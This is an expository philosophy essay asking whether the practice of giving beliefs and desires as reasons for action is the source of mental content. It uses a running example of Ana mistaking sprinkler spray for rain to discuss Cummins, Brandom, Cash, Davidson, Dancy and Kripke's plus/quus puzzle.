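# Giving beliefs and desires as reasons for action: is this practice the source of mental content, and can it be reduced to natural facts?

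## What a belief's content and target are, and why their source is disputed

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief about the weather has it, as do a hope for sunshine, a map of Lisbon and the word "dog", but a stone does not. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Intentionality has no special connection with intending to do something, since an intention is just one of many states that have it, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Philosophers still disagree about where it comes from.

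Suppose Ana sees spray from a lawn sprinkler on the window, mistakes it for rain and picks up her umbrella. If a colleague asks why she took an umbrella on a dry morning, the natural reply is that she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. People routinely explain each other's actions this way, and the practice has standards. For someone who wants to stay dry, believing that it is raining is a reason to take the umbrella, not to leave it behind.

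Some philosophers hold that this practice of reason-giving makes Ana's belief a belief about rain. Others hold that some natural relation between a state in Ana's head and the weather makes it about rain, and that her colleagues only report a belief she already has.

### Content, target and error

Ana believes that it is raining, but it isn't. The content of a state is what it represents, and the content of Ana's belief is "it is raining". Content determines when the state is correct, so a belief with this content is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. The belief also has a target, which is the thing or situation to which Ana applies her representation on this occasion, in this case the weather outside. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between content and target, as in Ana's belief.

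The distinction between content and target comes from Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), which introduces it with a chess program. In an endgame, the program tests a king move. A look-ahead routine works out which position would follow and stores the result as a matrix of squares and pieces. On this occasion it stores the wrong matrix, one that describes a stalemate, so the program rejects the move. The matrix describes that stalemate accurately. The error lies in using it for the position after the king move, which is a different position.

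On this picture, a representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it, which Cummins calls an "intender". A chess program, for example, might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever matrix is stored there as the current position. The intender's function and the state of the board together determine the target, regardless of the stored matrix's content. If a representation's content determined its target, the two could never differ, and no representation could be in error.

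In Ana's case, some mechanism has the function of representing the weather outside, and this morning it produced a representation of rain. That representation's own content is just *rain*. Cummins calls the representation as applied to the weather an application. The application has the content "it is raining", and beliefs get their contents from applications.

In Ana's case error and falsehood occur together, but either can occur without the other. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognize letters more easily in words than alone, and also the broader truth that they recognize letters more easily in words and pronounceable non-words than alone. The student remembers only the first and gives it when an exam question asks for the best description of the effect. The answer is true, but it is an error because the target was the broader truth. The reverse happens in a proof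 by contradiction, where a mathematician makes no error in representing something false because the proof requires it. Two beliefs can also have the same content but different targets. Someone checking what is in the basket and someone looking for the cat may both conclude that the cat is in the basket, but if they were mistaken, the first would be wrong about what is in the basket and the second about where the cat is.

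So a theory of content does only part of the work. Something must also settle what Ana was applying her representation of rain *to*. (Cummins himself reserves the word "intentionality" for this relation to a target and uses "meaning" for content. The wider usage, which covers both, is more common.)

### Why a cause cannot be mistaken

Some meaning in nature involves no minds. Clouds mean rain and smoke means fire because the one regularly goes with the other. As Tim Crane explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), many theories of content start from regularities like these in an attempt to explain how thoughts have content.

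On the crudest causal theory, Ana's state means whatever causes it. Rain usually causes it, but this morning a sprinkler did. If everything that causes the state belongs to its content, then the content is "rain or sprinkler spray". There was sprinkler spray, so the theory makes Ana's belief true, when in fact it was false. Jerry Fodor, one of the main defenders of causal theories, named this the disjunction problem.

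Any account that uses only causes faces this difficulty. Water hit the glass, light reached Ana's eyes, neurons fired, and her hand closed on the umbrella. Each event followed from the one before as it would have on a rainy day, and none was mistaken in the sense that Ana was. Identifying a mistake requires a standard by which sprinkler spray was the wrong thing to set off that state, and a list of causes contains no such standard. Causal and biological theorists propose to supply one by privileging some causes over others or by appealing to what the mechanism evolved to do. Cummins found the cures for the disjunction problem available in 1996 "rather precious, hence not really convincing".

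Mason Cash, whose work states the practice account most directly, calls the difficulty the normativity problem. In *The normativity problem*, Cash (2008) argues that having determinate content means being able to represent things correctly or incorrectly, and that correctness is a matter of norms, or standards for what one should do or think. A natural science that describes only what happens seems unable to account for such norms.

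The problem remains even if we drop the word "norm". One could fairly say that a correct belief is just a true one, and that truth is a match with the facts that involves no "ought". But we would still have to explain why Ana's belief has to match rain, and not rain-or-spray, to be true.

### Original and derived intentionality

Ana sticks a note reading "It's raining" to the door for her flatmate. The ink is about the weather only because people write and read such notes. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality, because it comes from the people who use the note. Original intentionality would be aboutness that a thing has without getting it from anything else. On the usual view, which Crane illustrates with the sentences in a book, the ink's intentionality derives from the minds of the writer and reader, whose own intentionality is original.

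*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) defends that order, in which thoughts come first and language and street signs get their content from them. It also mentions that someone might imagine the reverse, with meaningful language first and thoughts drawing on it. The practice account is a version of the reverse order. In his doctoral thesis, *Intentionality in Action* (2000), Cash goes further and denies that anything has original intentionality. A serve in tennis counts as an ace because of the way people play tennis, and Ana's belief counts as being about rain because of the way people give reasons. Cash hesitates even to call this intentionality "derived", because the practices it comes from are not themselves about anything.

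### Three things a naturalist might offer

Nearly everyone in this debate is a naturalist, at least in thinking that minds belong to the natural world and that explaining them should require nothing supernatural. But they make very different promises about how they will explain minds.

The most ambitious is a reduction, which would state what it is for Ana's state to have the content "it is raining" without using words like "means", "refers", "true", "believes" or "desires". Fodor's slogan, which Crane quotes, was that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". Cummins also wants a reduction, but his reason has more to do with method than with what exists. Defining representation in terms of meaning would be circular. And since cognitive science explains thinking by appeal to representations, it gains nothing from a definition of representation in terms of thinking or rationality.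 This is a serious objection to the practice account, or at least to using it as a foundation for cognitive science.

A naturalist could also claim only that content depends on natural facts, not that it can be reduced to them. Whether a serve was an ace depends entirely on natural facts, if these include the habits and training of everyone who plays and umpires, so two worlds alike in all those facts could not differ in which serves were aces. It doesn't follow that anyone could define "ace" in the vocabulary of physics. Cash's thesis draws on the philosopher Jeff Foss for the similar view that reductions to physics are rare in science, and that a field becomes respectable by positing nothing that physics rules out and by exchanging information with other sciences. But saying that content depends on natural facts doesn't explain why these particular facts go with this particular content.

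Another project is natural history, which explains how contentful thoughts arose in a world that had none. Cash's 2008 paper uses evolution only for this purpose. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) propose recasting the whole debate as a search for content's origins. *Evolving Enactivism* pursues the same project using anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience, a wider set of tools than a strict reductionist would allow. But a history of content could succeed completely without answering the reductionist's question of what having content consists in, just as a history of money can explain how shells came to be accepted as payment without explaining what being money consists in.

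According to *Intentionality and Naturalism*, a failure to naturalize content should trouble us only if it would show that content is unreal, or something about as bad, and if there is good reason to think that naturalizing content in that same sense is impossible. Cash thinks that content is irreducible but real. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, argues that decades of failed attempts to naturalize content should make eliminativism, the view that nothing has content, the default. That inference looks too quick if content may depend on natural facts without being reducible to them.

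### Where theories locate the source

The title of Veit's paper refers to a 1990 essay in which the American philosopher John Haugeland assigned theories of intentionality to the bases of a baseball field, according to where they locate original intentionality. The neo-Cartesians, at first base, locate it inside the mind, in individual mental states. Haugeland put Fodor and Cummins there. The neo-behaviorists, at second base, include W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett. They look to the behaviour of the whole system and ask when it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's version is a form of interpretationism, the view that having a belief consists in the best interpretation of one's behaviour assigning it. The neo-pragmatists, at third base, hold that intentionality is fundamentally a social institution.

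Veit objects that second base is too permissive, since one can usefully ascribe to a mousetrap the desire to kill a mouse. Third base seems too restrictive because, as Haugeland himself noted, it excludes animals, robots without a society and any human being who grew up alone.

The natural-relation account belongs at first base. On this account, Ana's belief is a state inside her that has its content because of how it is related to rain: rain causes it in the right conditions, or it carries information about rain, or natural selection favoured the mechanism behind it for responding to rain. The relation doesn't have to involve other people, so Ana would have believed that it was raining even if no one had ever asked anyone for a reason. Citing her belief explains her behaviour because the belief already had that content. First base covers slightly more than this account. John Searle, whom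 Haugeland placed in the outfield behind it, holds that brains produce intrinsic intentionality and leaves it to future science to explain how.

The third account, the practice account, says that people who give and ask for reasons count Ana's picking up the umbrella as the act of someone who believes that it is raining. The norms of that practice entitle others to attribute the belief to her and also hold her to it, so she ought to be surprised by the dry pavement, and she owes an explanation if she has just hung out the washing. These norms settle both the content of her belief and its target. The processes in her brain make all this possible, but they have content only indirectly, through the practice. In *Normativity Is The Mother Of Intention*, Cash (2009) compares them to a queen in chess, which is not itself about the opposing king, although a player can use it to threaten him. Cash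 allows that the practice can make some brain states representations, but maintains that nothing is objectively a representation.

This account goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said in the 1930s that if we had to name the life of a sign, we should say that it was its use. He later argued that any statement of a rule can be interpreted in many ways, so following a rule must ultimately rest on what people with shared training treat as obeying or breaking it. Wilfrid Sellars added in 1956 that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in a "space of reasons", where one can justify what one says. Robert Brandom built a full theory of content on these ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Its basic notions are commitment (what a speaker is answerable for) and entitlement (what the speaker has the right to claim or do). Cash draws heavily on Brandom, but he treats the norms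 as properties of the group, whereas Brandom grounds them in dealings between individuals.

The 2008 paper adds a name for the practice that matters, "giving intentional states as reasons for actions", and the claim that both contents and targets are "irreducibly normative". Haugeland placed himself on third base in 1990, but by 1998 he was arguing that neither biological nor social rules provide a foundation for telling the truth, as Toribio (2008) reports in *Normativity*.

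It also matters which norm we judge Ana by. By an objective standard she was wrong, since the weather was dry. By the standard of rationality she may have done nothing wrong, given what she saw. By the standard of a shared practice, anyone who had noticed the sprinkler would be right to correct her. Cash's *Thoughts and oughts* (2008) defends the view that the third kind of norm constitutes content, while accommodating the insights behind the other two. It also addresses the worry that if Ana's belief has its content because other people judge that she has it, their judgments have contents too, and those contents also need a source.

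## How citing a belief and a desire gives a reason for action

People cite Ana's belief to explain what she did, whatever gives that belief its content. She took the umbrella because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Donald Davidson analysed such explanations in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He called them rationalizations, without the usual suggestion of making excuses afterwards. A rationalization gives the agent's own reason by showing what she saw, or thought she saw, in the action.

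### What the agent saw in the action

To give Ana's reason for taking the umbrella, we have to say what about taking it appealed to her, not just that it did. Davidson therefore requires both a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ana is in favour of doing things that keep her dry, and she believes that taking the umbrella is one of them. Davidson calls this pair her primary reason. She thinks that the umbrella will keep her dry only because she thinks that it is raining, but this further belief is not, strictly speaking, part of the pair.

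"Pro-attitude" is a deliberately loose term that covers desires, moral principles, tastes, passing whims, and social conventions that a person has taken on. A person can have a pro-attitude toward an action without thinking it a good idea. Davidson imagines a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He holds that these are four descriptions of one action. Wanting to turn on the light was his reason for flipping the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler, even though the two were the same event. Davidson therefore holds that a pro-attitude and a belief are the primary reason for an action *under a description* only if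 the attitude favours actions with a certain property and the belief is that the action, under that description, has the property.

Unlike other explanations, rationalizations also justify, if only in a very thin sense. From Ana's point of view, there was something to be said for taking the umbrella, whereas explaining why a branch broke in the wind doesn't justify anything. Davidson agreed with Wittgenstein's followers that learning someone's reason gives us a new description of what the person did. We may learn that a raised arm was a signal, or that handing over money was the repayment of a debt, and both descriptions make sense only against a background of rules and expectations. Unlike those followers, he held that the reason must also cause the action.

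### A question, an answer and a challenge

In conversation, people seldom state both the belief and the desire that make up a primary reason. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben meets her at her door to walk to work and asks why she has an umbrella. "It's raining," she says. Ben has just walked over in dry weather, so he tells her it isn't. She points to the water on the window. He says the lawn sprinkler did that. Ana looks out at the dry pavement, says "I thought it was raining", and puts the umbrella back.

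Robert Brandom describes such exchanges as scorekeeping. Each person keeps track of what everyone in the conversation is committed to and entitled to, and a remark gets its significance from how it changes this score. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom (1998) includes both beliefs and intentions in the score. To believe something is to acknowledge a commitment to its being so, and to intend something is to acknowledge a commitment to making it so. Each commitment belongs to a network of inferences in which some claims count as evidence for it, others follow from it, and others are incompatible with it.

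Ben can start keeping score before Ana says anything. On Brandom's view, people license others to infer their beliefs from their intentional actions as well as from their words, so the umbrella in her hand already lets Ben put her down as expecting rain. Her answer confirms the entry. It also offers the rain as what entitles her to take the umbrella. From then on, the score that Ben keeps for Ana might go like this:

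| What has just happened | What Ben takes Ana to be committed to | What Ben takes Ana to be entitled to | What Ben himself accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says that it is raining | It is raining; the pavement is wet; she will take the umbrella | Open, since Ben has grounds for a challenge | It is dry |
| She points to the window | The same, and also that there is water on the window | The claim that it is raining, and taking the umbrella because of it | It is dry; the sprinkler wet the window |
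| She hears about the sprinkler and sees the pavement | It is raining, until she takes that back; the pavement is dry | The claim that the pavement is dry, but no longer the claim that it is raining | The same as before |
| She says that she thought it was raining | It is dry; the sprinkler wet the window | Both of these claims | The same, and also that she took the umbrella because she believed it was raining |

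After Ana points to the window, Ben thinks she is wrong but entitled to her opinion. He can think both because he judges the truth of her claim by what he himself accepts, and her entitlement to it by the evidence she has. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom explains knowledge in the same terms. If Ben took Ana to be committed and entitled to the claim that it was raining, and also accepted the claim himself, he would be treating her as knowing it.

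Once Ana has seen the pavement, she can also be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If she went on insisting that it was raining, Ben would hold her to that claim and ask her to defend it, which she could do by giving further evidence or by referring him to someone in a position to know. Ben's score also includes commitments that Ana wouldn't admit to. If she has washing on the line, he can count her as committed to its getting wet, whether or not the thought has crossed her mind.

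Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. Ana's case supports at least the objection to the comparison. People who are obliged to do something are normally also permitted to do it, but Ana can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Laurier proposes to work with entitlements and with people's *acknowledgements* of commitments. That would avoid the comparison, but it isn't obvious how it would deal with the washing, since Ana has acknowledged nothing about it.

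### From the rain to the umbrella

When Ana answered "It's raining", she didn't mention wanting to stay dry. The obvious explanation is that she left out half of her reason because Ben could supply it himself, but Brandom denies that she left anything out.

He considers three pieces of practical reasoning, each going from a belief to an intention. In the first, someone believes that only opening her umbrella will keep her dry, so she decides to open it. In the second, a man decides to wear a necktie because he is a bank employee on his way to work. In the third, someone decides not to repeat gossip because doing so would harm another person to no purpose. A follower of Davidson would say that each argument has a missing premise: that the first person wants to stay dry, that bank employees are required to wear neckties, and that it is wrong to harm people to no purpose.

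Brandom replies that an inference can be good without an added premise. From "Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia" we can infer that Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh, because of what "east" and "west" mean. Following Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom calls such inferences materially good. Adding a premise of the form "if the first is true, so is the second" would also make the argument valid in virtue of its logical form. Brandom wants to treat "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" in the same way as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet".

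Brandom says we know that the inference to using an umbrella fails for someone with a *contrary* desire, such as Gene Kelly's desire to sing and dance in the rain, but not that it fails for everyone who lacks the desire to stay dry. Its failure in Kelly's case would show that the desire to stay dry was a hidden premise only if adding a premise could never spoil a good inference. In everyday reasoning, it often does. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If the match in that field is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, it will light, unless someone has pumped the oxygen out of the room. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. Brandom thinks that no one could list all the possible spoilers in advance, and that people who add "other things being equal" are only acknowledging that there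 are some.

For example, Ana wrongly inferred from water on the window that it was raining. Her inference was good until Ben mentioned the sprinkler, but it would be odd to say she had been relying all along on the premise that no sprinkler was running.

Brandom still needs an account of what people do when they say that Ana wants to stay dry. He compares "wants" to "if". People could treat one claim as following from another before they had the word "if", and the word let them say that it followed. Suppose Ben accepts Ana's step from "only my umbrella will keep me dry" to opening it. He would also accept a step from "only standing under the awning will keep me dry" to standing there, and from "only remaining in the car will keep me dry" to staying put. By accepting these steps, he already treats her as preferring to stay dry. When he says "Ana wants to stay dry", he makes explicit his endorsement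 of the whole pattern.

The other two patterns differ in whom they apply to. Ben will accept the necktie inference for anyone he takes to be a bank employee, whatever that person wants, and even if they don't realize that the job gives them a reason to wear one. "Bank employees are required to wear neckties" expresses that endorsement. He will accept the gossip inference for everyone, whatever their jobs or preferences, and "one ought not to harm people to no purpose" expresses this. Brandom doesn't claim that these are the only patterns. He objects that Hume's followers try to turn every reason into the first kind by insisting on a desire, and Kant's followers into the third by insisting on an obligation.

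This refutes the simplest argument for a missing premise, but it leaves a problem about indifference. Someone who doesn't mind getting wet has no contrary desire, but rain still seems to give him no reason to open an umbrella. Brandom can say that Ben wouldn't endorse the pattern in this man's case. But then Ben needs a basis for treating the man differently from Ana, and the natural one is that Ana wants to stay dry and the man doesn't. Brandom would have to find that basis in what Ana and the man say and do across many such situations, without assuming that their desires are already fixed. That may be possible, but the comparison with "if" doesn't show how.

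Davidson could also accept more of this than Brandom suggests. He says that one can always construct a syllogism whose premises correspond to the agent's belief and attitude, but he offers this as part of an analysis of acting for a reason, not as a claim that agents go through the syllogism in their heads. He later gave up the idea that a person's reasons are related to the action by deduction. He and Brandom disagree more deeply about where to start. Davidson starts with beliefs and desires, and in 1963 he hoped to explain intentions in terms of them. Brandom starts with beliefs and intentions, understood as commitments, and explains desires in terms of the inferences that people endorse. Brandom's order suits the practice account better because it doesn't begin with desires that already have content.

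It also lets Brandom distinguish three things that are easily confused. Ana acts intentionally if, in taking the umbrella, she acknowledges a commitment to taking it. She acts *with* a reason if she is entitled to that commitment. She acts *for* a reason if proper reasoning led her to acknowledge it. Brandom therefore rejects Davidson's claim that whoever acts with an intention acts for a reason. People can commit themselves to an action without being entitled to that commitment, just as they can make claims without evidence. But he adds that we would not treat people as having intentions unless most of what they did made sense.

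### What licenses Ben to attribute a belief, and what follows

Cash draws on J. L. Austin for the details of what entitles one person to say what another believes. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, studied acts that people perform by speaking, such as promising, betting and forgiving, and listed the ways they can go wrong. A bet, for example, is defective if the person placing it doesn't intend to pay up. Cash argues that saying what someone believes or intends is also an act with conditions of this kind.

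Cash's example is "Mason intends to get the chapter written tonight", said of himself while he was writing his thesis. The circumstances have to support the claim. He may have announced the intention, or he may have turned down an invitation, told his partner he will be home late and disconnected the phone. The speaker must know of some such evidence, believe what she is saying and be ready to give her grounds if asked. Later events also matter. If Cash did all these things and then went home to watch television, people would begin to suspect he had only been pretending.

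The standards for attributing beliefs and desires are public. Cash contrasts his view with Dennett's, on which an observer is justified in attributing a belief if doing so helps the observer predict what will happen. Suppose Ben finds that he can predict Ana quite well by assuming she thinks umbrellas bring luck. On Cash's view, their colleagues could still tell him that nothing she had said or done entitled him to attribute that belief to her.

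An attribution also changes what other people may expect of the person. "Expect" can mean predict, as when we expect rain because the sky is dark, or hold someone to something, as when we expect a friend to turn up because she said she would. We can complain only when an expectation of the second kind isn't met. If a friend invites Cash to the cinema, we can easily predict that he will decline, but he also *ought* to decline, given what he intends. If the chapter isn't finished in the morning, people who rightly took him to intend to finish it may ask him what happened. Cash thinks this helps explain why we can predict people so well from their beliefs and intentions, since people try to live up to the states that others rightly attribute to them. This can only be part of the explanation, though, because we also predict what a cat will do from what it wants, and cats don't try to live up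 to what we attribute to them.

The same standards apply when Ana says what she herself believes. She has more to go on than Ben, because she has heard all her own remarks, including the silent ones, but she has no private source that settles the matter. Ben can point to how she has been acting and tell her that she doesn't believe what she says she does. Even so, Cash holds that when Ana attributes a belief or an intention to herself, she does more than describe or predict her own behaviour. The norms that license Ben to infer her belief from her behaviour also govern what she should do next, given that belief. If she accepts that the belief is correctly attributed to her, she can't refuse the obligations that come with it. Usually nobody says any of this aloud, but Ana tacitly accepts the same obligations by behaving in a way that licenses Ben to attribute the belief to her.

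Cash says that attributing an intention to yourself is like making a promise to yourself, and also to other people if you have given them reason to attribute it to you. This comparison goes too far, since Ana didn't break her word to Ben when she put the umbrella back. Brandom expressly rejects it, arguing that the commitment in an intention is not owed to anyone in particular and that people may change their minds at any time, essentially without penalty. But while the commitment lasts, it affects what else they should think and do.

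Accepting an obligation in Cash's sense also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Ana might say "I should take an umbrella" and then walk out without one. Brandom explains such weakness of will by saying that she has attributed a commitment to herself, but this doesn't affect her conduct as acknowledging the commitment, by saying "I shall", normally would. So the obligations Cash describes are best understood as ones that other people may hold her to.

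### Whether the reason is a belief or a fact

When Ben asked Ana for her reason, she first mentioned the weather, not her own mind. Davidson noticed that people often explain what they did this way, by saying things like "The paper said it was going to snow" or "You stepped on my toes". The claim in such an answer would, if true, support the agent's belief or attitude, so the answer often justifies the action as well as explaining it. But Davidson thought the explanation depended on the belief. Your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe you did it, and that belief explains what I did even if it is false.

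Other philosophers deny that a person's reasons for acting are mental states. Maria Alvarez sets out their case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Jonathan Dancy, for example, points out that people can act for good reasons. A good reason to take an umbrella is that it is raining, which is a fact about the weather. If Ana's reasons for acting were always states of her mind, she could never take the umbrella for that reason, even on a wet day. One could reply that her reason is a mental state whose content, "it is raining", is a good reason. Dancy objects that the content of a mental state is not itself a mental state, so if the content is the reason, her reason is not a mental state.

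But his argument depends on the assumption that someone acts for a good reason only if the reason for which they act is the same thing as the reason that favours the action. A defender of Davidson can deny this and say that it is enough for Ana's belief to represent the rain correctly.

Another argument comes from the way people deliberate. Alvarez's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Even at his most jealous, Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about what he believes. Similarly, Ana thinks about the weather when she decides whether to take an umbrella. People do sometimes treat their own beliefs as reasons, but those cases look different. If Ana kept believing on dry days that it was raining, having that belief would be a reason to get her eyes tested.

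Alvarez therefore separates two questions that philosophers used to treat as one. A *motivating* reason is what the agent takes to count in favour of the action, which for Othello is Desdemona's supposed infidelity. An *explanatory* reason is whatever explains the action, here the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful. Ana's motivating reason was the apparent fact that it was raining, and the explanatory reason was that she believed it. On this division, Davidson was mostly answering a question about explanation and Dancy a question about motivation. Pamela Hieronymi's *Reasons for Action* (2011) also argues that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of an action.

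The distinction removes much of the dispute, but it doesn't let us do without the belief. It wasn't raining, and what isn't the case can't explain anything. Mark Okrent's *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* extends this point to cases in which the agent gets things right. A hunting lion crouches in the grass when a buffalo is upwind. But the lion may fail to notice the buffalo or may misjudge where it is, so the buffalo's position alone doesn't explain what the lion does. Okrent concludes that even in a successful hunt, what the lion perceives and what it wants together explain its behavior. In the same way, one explanation covers what Ana does both on the sprinkler morning and on a morning of real rain. Someone who thinks reasons are facts could fairly answer that on a wet day the rain is her reason, and that noticing it only allows it to be her reason. But this answer doesn't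 cover the sprinkler morning, when there was no rain to notice.

Some psychologists think that children learn to explain actions by facts before they can explain them by beliefs. In the standard false-belief test, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in one place, and someone moves it while he is away. Children can usually say where Max will look from about the age of four. Younger children tend to say he will go where the chocolate is now. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, argue that the test requires a child to consider Max's own perspective on his reasons, and that children cannot deliberately switch to it before they are about four. On this view, a three-year-old makes sense of people by what Peters, who discusses the proposal, calls "objective facts" that help them reach their goals. The child therefore thinks Max has a reason to go to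 the new place, because the chocolate is there.

An experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues seems to point the other way. In it, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to open an empty box after a toy had been moved from it to another box. If the adult had seen the move, the children helped him open the empty box. If he hadn't, they tended to go to the box that contained the toy, apparently because they realized he wanted it. Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that the children could represent what the adult believed. Pierre Jacob's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, published by Cognition and Culture, discusses a challenge from Priewasser and colleagues, who think that an understanding of objective reasons could explain the same behaviour. Perner and Roessler attribute infants' early sensitivity to false beliefs to an unconscious grasp of regularities in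 what people do. So it remains uncertain whether fact-based explanation comes first. Even if it does, we can't infer which kind of explanation is more basic for adults from the order in which children learn them.

Ben's score shows what adults gain by citing beliefs. If Ben says that Ana has an umbrella because it is raining, he commits himself to the claim that it is raining. If he says that she has it because she believes it is raining, he attributes that commitment to her without taking it on himself. The first explanation is usually enough when he agrees with her, but he needs the second when he knows that she is wrong or can't tell whether she is right. Ana needed the second kind of explanation herself once she had seen the pavement.

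This makes Cash's description of the practice as giving *intentional states* as reasons too narrow, since people often give reasons by mentioning only facts. Brandom's version can accommodate this, because he starts with how people make and defend claims about anything at all, and he holds that they can give reasons for actions only because they can already do that. But explanations that cite beliefs remain indispensable in cases of error, and error is what a theory of content most needs to explain. On the dry morning there was no rain for Ana to act on, and the "apparent fact" that stands in for it is just what she believed, that it was raining. So Dancy and Alvarez rely on the content of her belief as much as Davidson does.

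## The argument that reason-giving constitutes content

On the sprinkler morning Ana believed something, and what she believed was false. Defenders of the practice account start from the possibility of errors like hers and argue that only shared norms could have given her belief the content it had. In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A state has content only if there is a difference between applying it correctly and applying it incorrectly.
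2. Norms make that difference, so a state has no content unless some norm is in force for it.
3. These norms are either objective norms of correctness, or one individual's norms of rationality, or norms that people share in a social practice.
4. Objective norms of correctness cannot give a state its content.
5. One individual's norms of rationality cannot do so either.
6. So a state gets its content from norms that people share in a social practice.

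The threefold division comes from Cash's *Thoughts and oughts*, which calls the norms objective, subjective and intersubjective. Cash argues that the intersubjective, or social, version improves on the other two and keeps their main insights, which is a weaker claim than saying the other two fail outright.

The conclusion doesn't yet mention reason-giving. Table manners are also a shared practice with norms, but breaching them doesn't make anyone's belief false. To get from social practices in general to reason-giving, the argument must add that beliefs and desires are the states people attribute when they explain and criticize actions. The norms for attributing them are therefore norms of giving reasons.

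### From "correct" to "ought"

Hardly anyone denies that a belief that it is raining is correct if it is raining and incorrect if it isn't, but philosophers disagree about whether this has anything to do with norms. Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that it plainly does, at least for words. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to green things and nothing else, and he thought that truths about how a speaker should use the word follow immediately. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, two of the main critics of this view, call this reasoning the simple argument in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009).

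They reply that "correct" has a use that implies no "ought". In this use, calling Ana's belief incorrect only classifies it as false. Sorting apples into red and green likewise implies nothing about which ones to eat. Jerry Fodor and Anandi Hattiangadi make the same argument. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, opposes the broader claim that an adequate theory of intentional states must include considerations of value that the natural sciences can do without. "Value" could cover both what is good and what is obligatory or permitted, which *What Does Intentional Normativism Require?* distinguishes as two kinds of normative judgment.

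Those who want an "ought" also have trouble formulating it. "Ana ought to believe something if and only if it is true" would oblige her to believe every truth, which she can't do. On a weaker rule, she ought to believe that it is raining *only if* it is raining. As Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist point out, this implies that on a dry morning she has no duty to believe it, but not that she has a duty not to believe it. Daniel Whiting suggests "may" instead, so that Ana may believe that it is raining if and only if it is. This rule demands nothing impossible and forbids the false belief, but Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that a permission is too weak to explain why people ought to follow their evidence.

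Besides, the "ought" could come from what people want. If Ana wants to stay dry, rain affects what she should wear, but nobody concludes that rain is normative. True beliefs may be similar, in that people ought to have them because they help people satisfy their desires.

The anti-normativists seem right that "correct" alone doesn't yield an "ought". But the "ought" they reject is one that follows from having a content, whereas the practice account needs norms that *determine* content. Glüer and Wikforss draw this distinction themselves. A passport entitles its holder to cross certain borders, but the rules for issuing passports are what make the booklet a passport. Either kind of norm can be accepted without the other. Someone could hold that shared norms make Ana's belief a belief about rain, but deny that its being about rain puts her under any obligation. Someone else could hold that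 people have a duty to believe only truths, but that a relation between Ana's brain and the weather gives her belief its content.

So the practice account can survive the failure of the simple argument, but its defenders can no longer cite the ordinary meaning of "correct" as evidence that content depends on norms. They have to show that facts without norms couldn't determine which applications are correct and which are incorrect. The mere possibility of error isn't enough to show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory can deal with error as long as whatever determines content allows for mistakes, and that requirement is stated without mentioning norms.

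A norm can constitute something and still be violated. Ice hockey's rule against spearing, or jabbing an opponent with one's stick, is part of what makes the game ice hockey. But a player who spears someone is still playing ice hockey, which is why he gets a penalty. Similarly, Ana's belief can be false and still be about rain.

Perhaps people can opt out of the practice, though. Bartosz Kaluziński's *Rules, practices, and assessment of linguistic behaviour* (2023; abstract on PhilArchive) discusses the objection that the rules of a practice bind only people who have consented to take part. Alan Millar accepts something close to this for words. He thinks a speaker who uses "green" to mean green is committed to using it accordingly, but she may have reasons to leave the practice, so it doesn't follow that she ought to keep using it that way. In 2009 Cash defended the practice account against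 the similar objection that social norms depend on an optional desire to conform.

This charge is a stronger objection to the view that norms are a source of obligation than to the view that they are a source of content. In football, a ball that crosses the line is a goal whether or not the goalkeeper cares about the game. It is also hard to see how anyone could leave the practice of reason-giving as one leaves a chess club, because if someone said she was leaving, people would ask her why.

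### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that ordinary facts about a person don't settle what she means. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines a sceptic who asks about a simple sum. Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. (Most people have, but for anyone there is some number larger than any they have dealt with.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise 5.

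| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum Ana did before today fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus all along, she ought now to answer 5, and 125 is a mistake. What fact about her makes it true that she meant plus?

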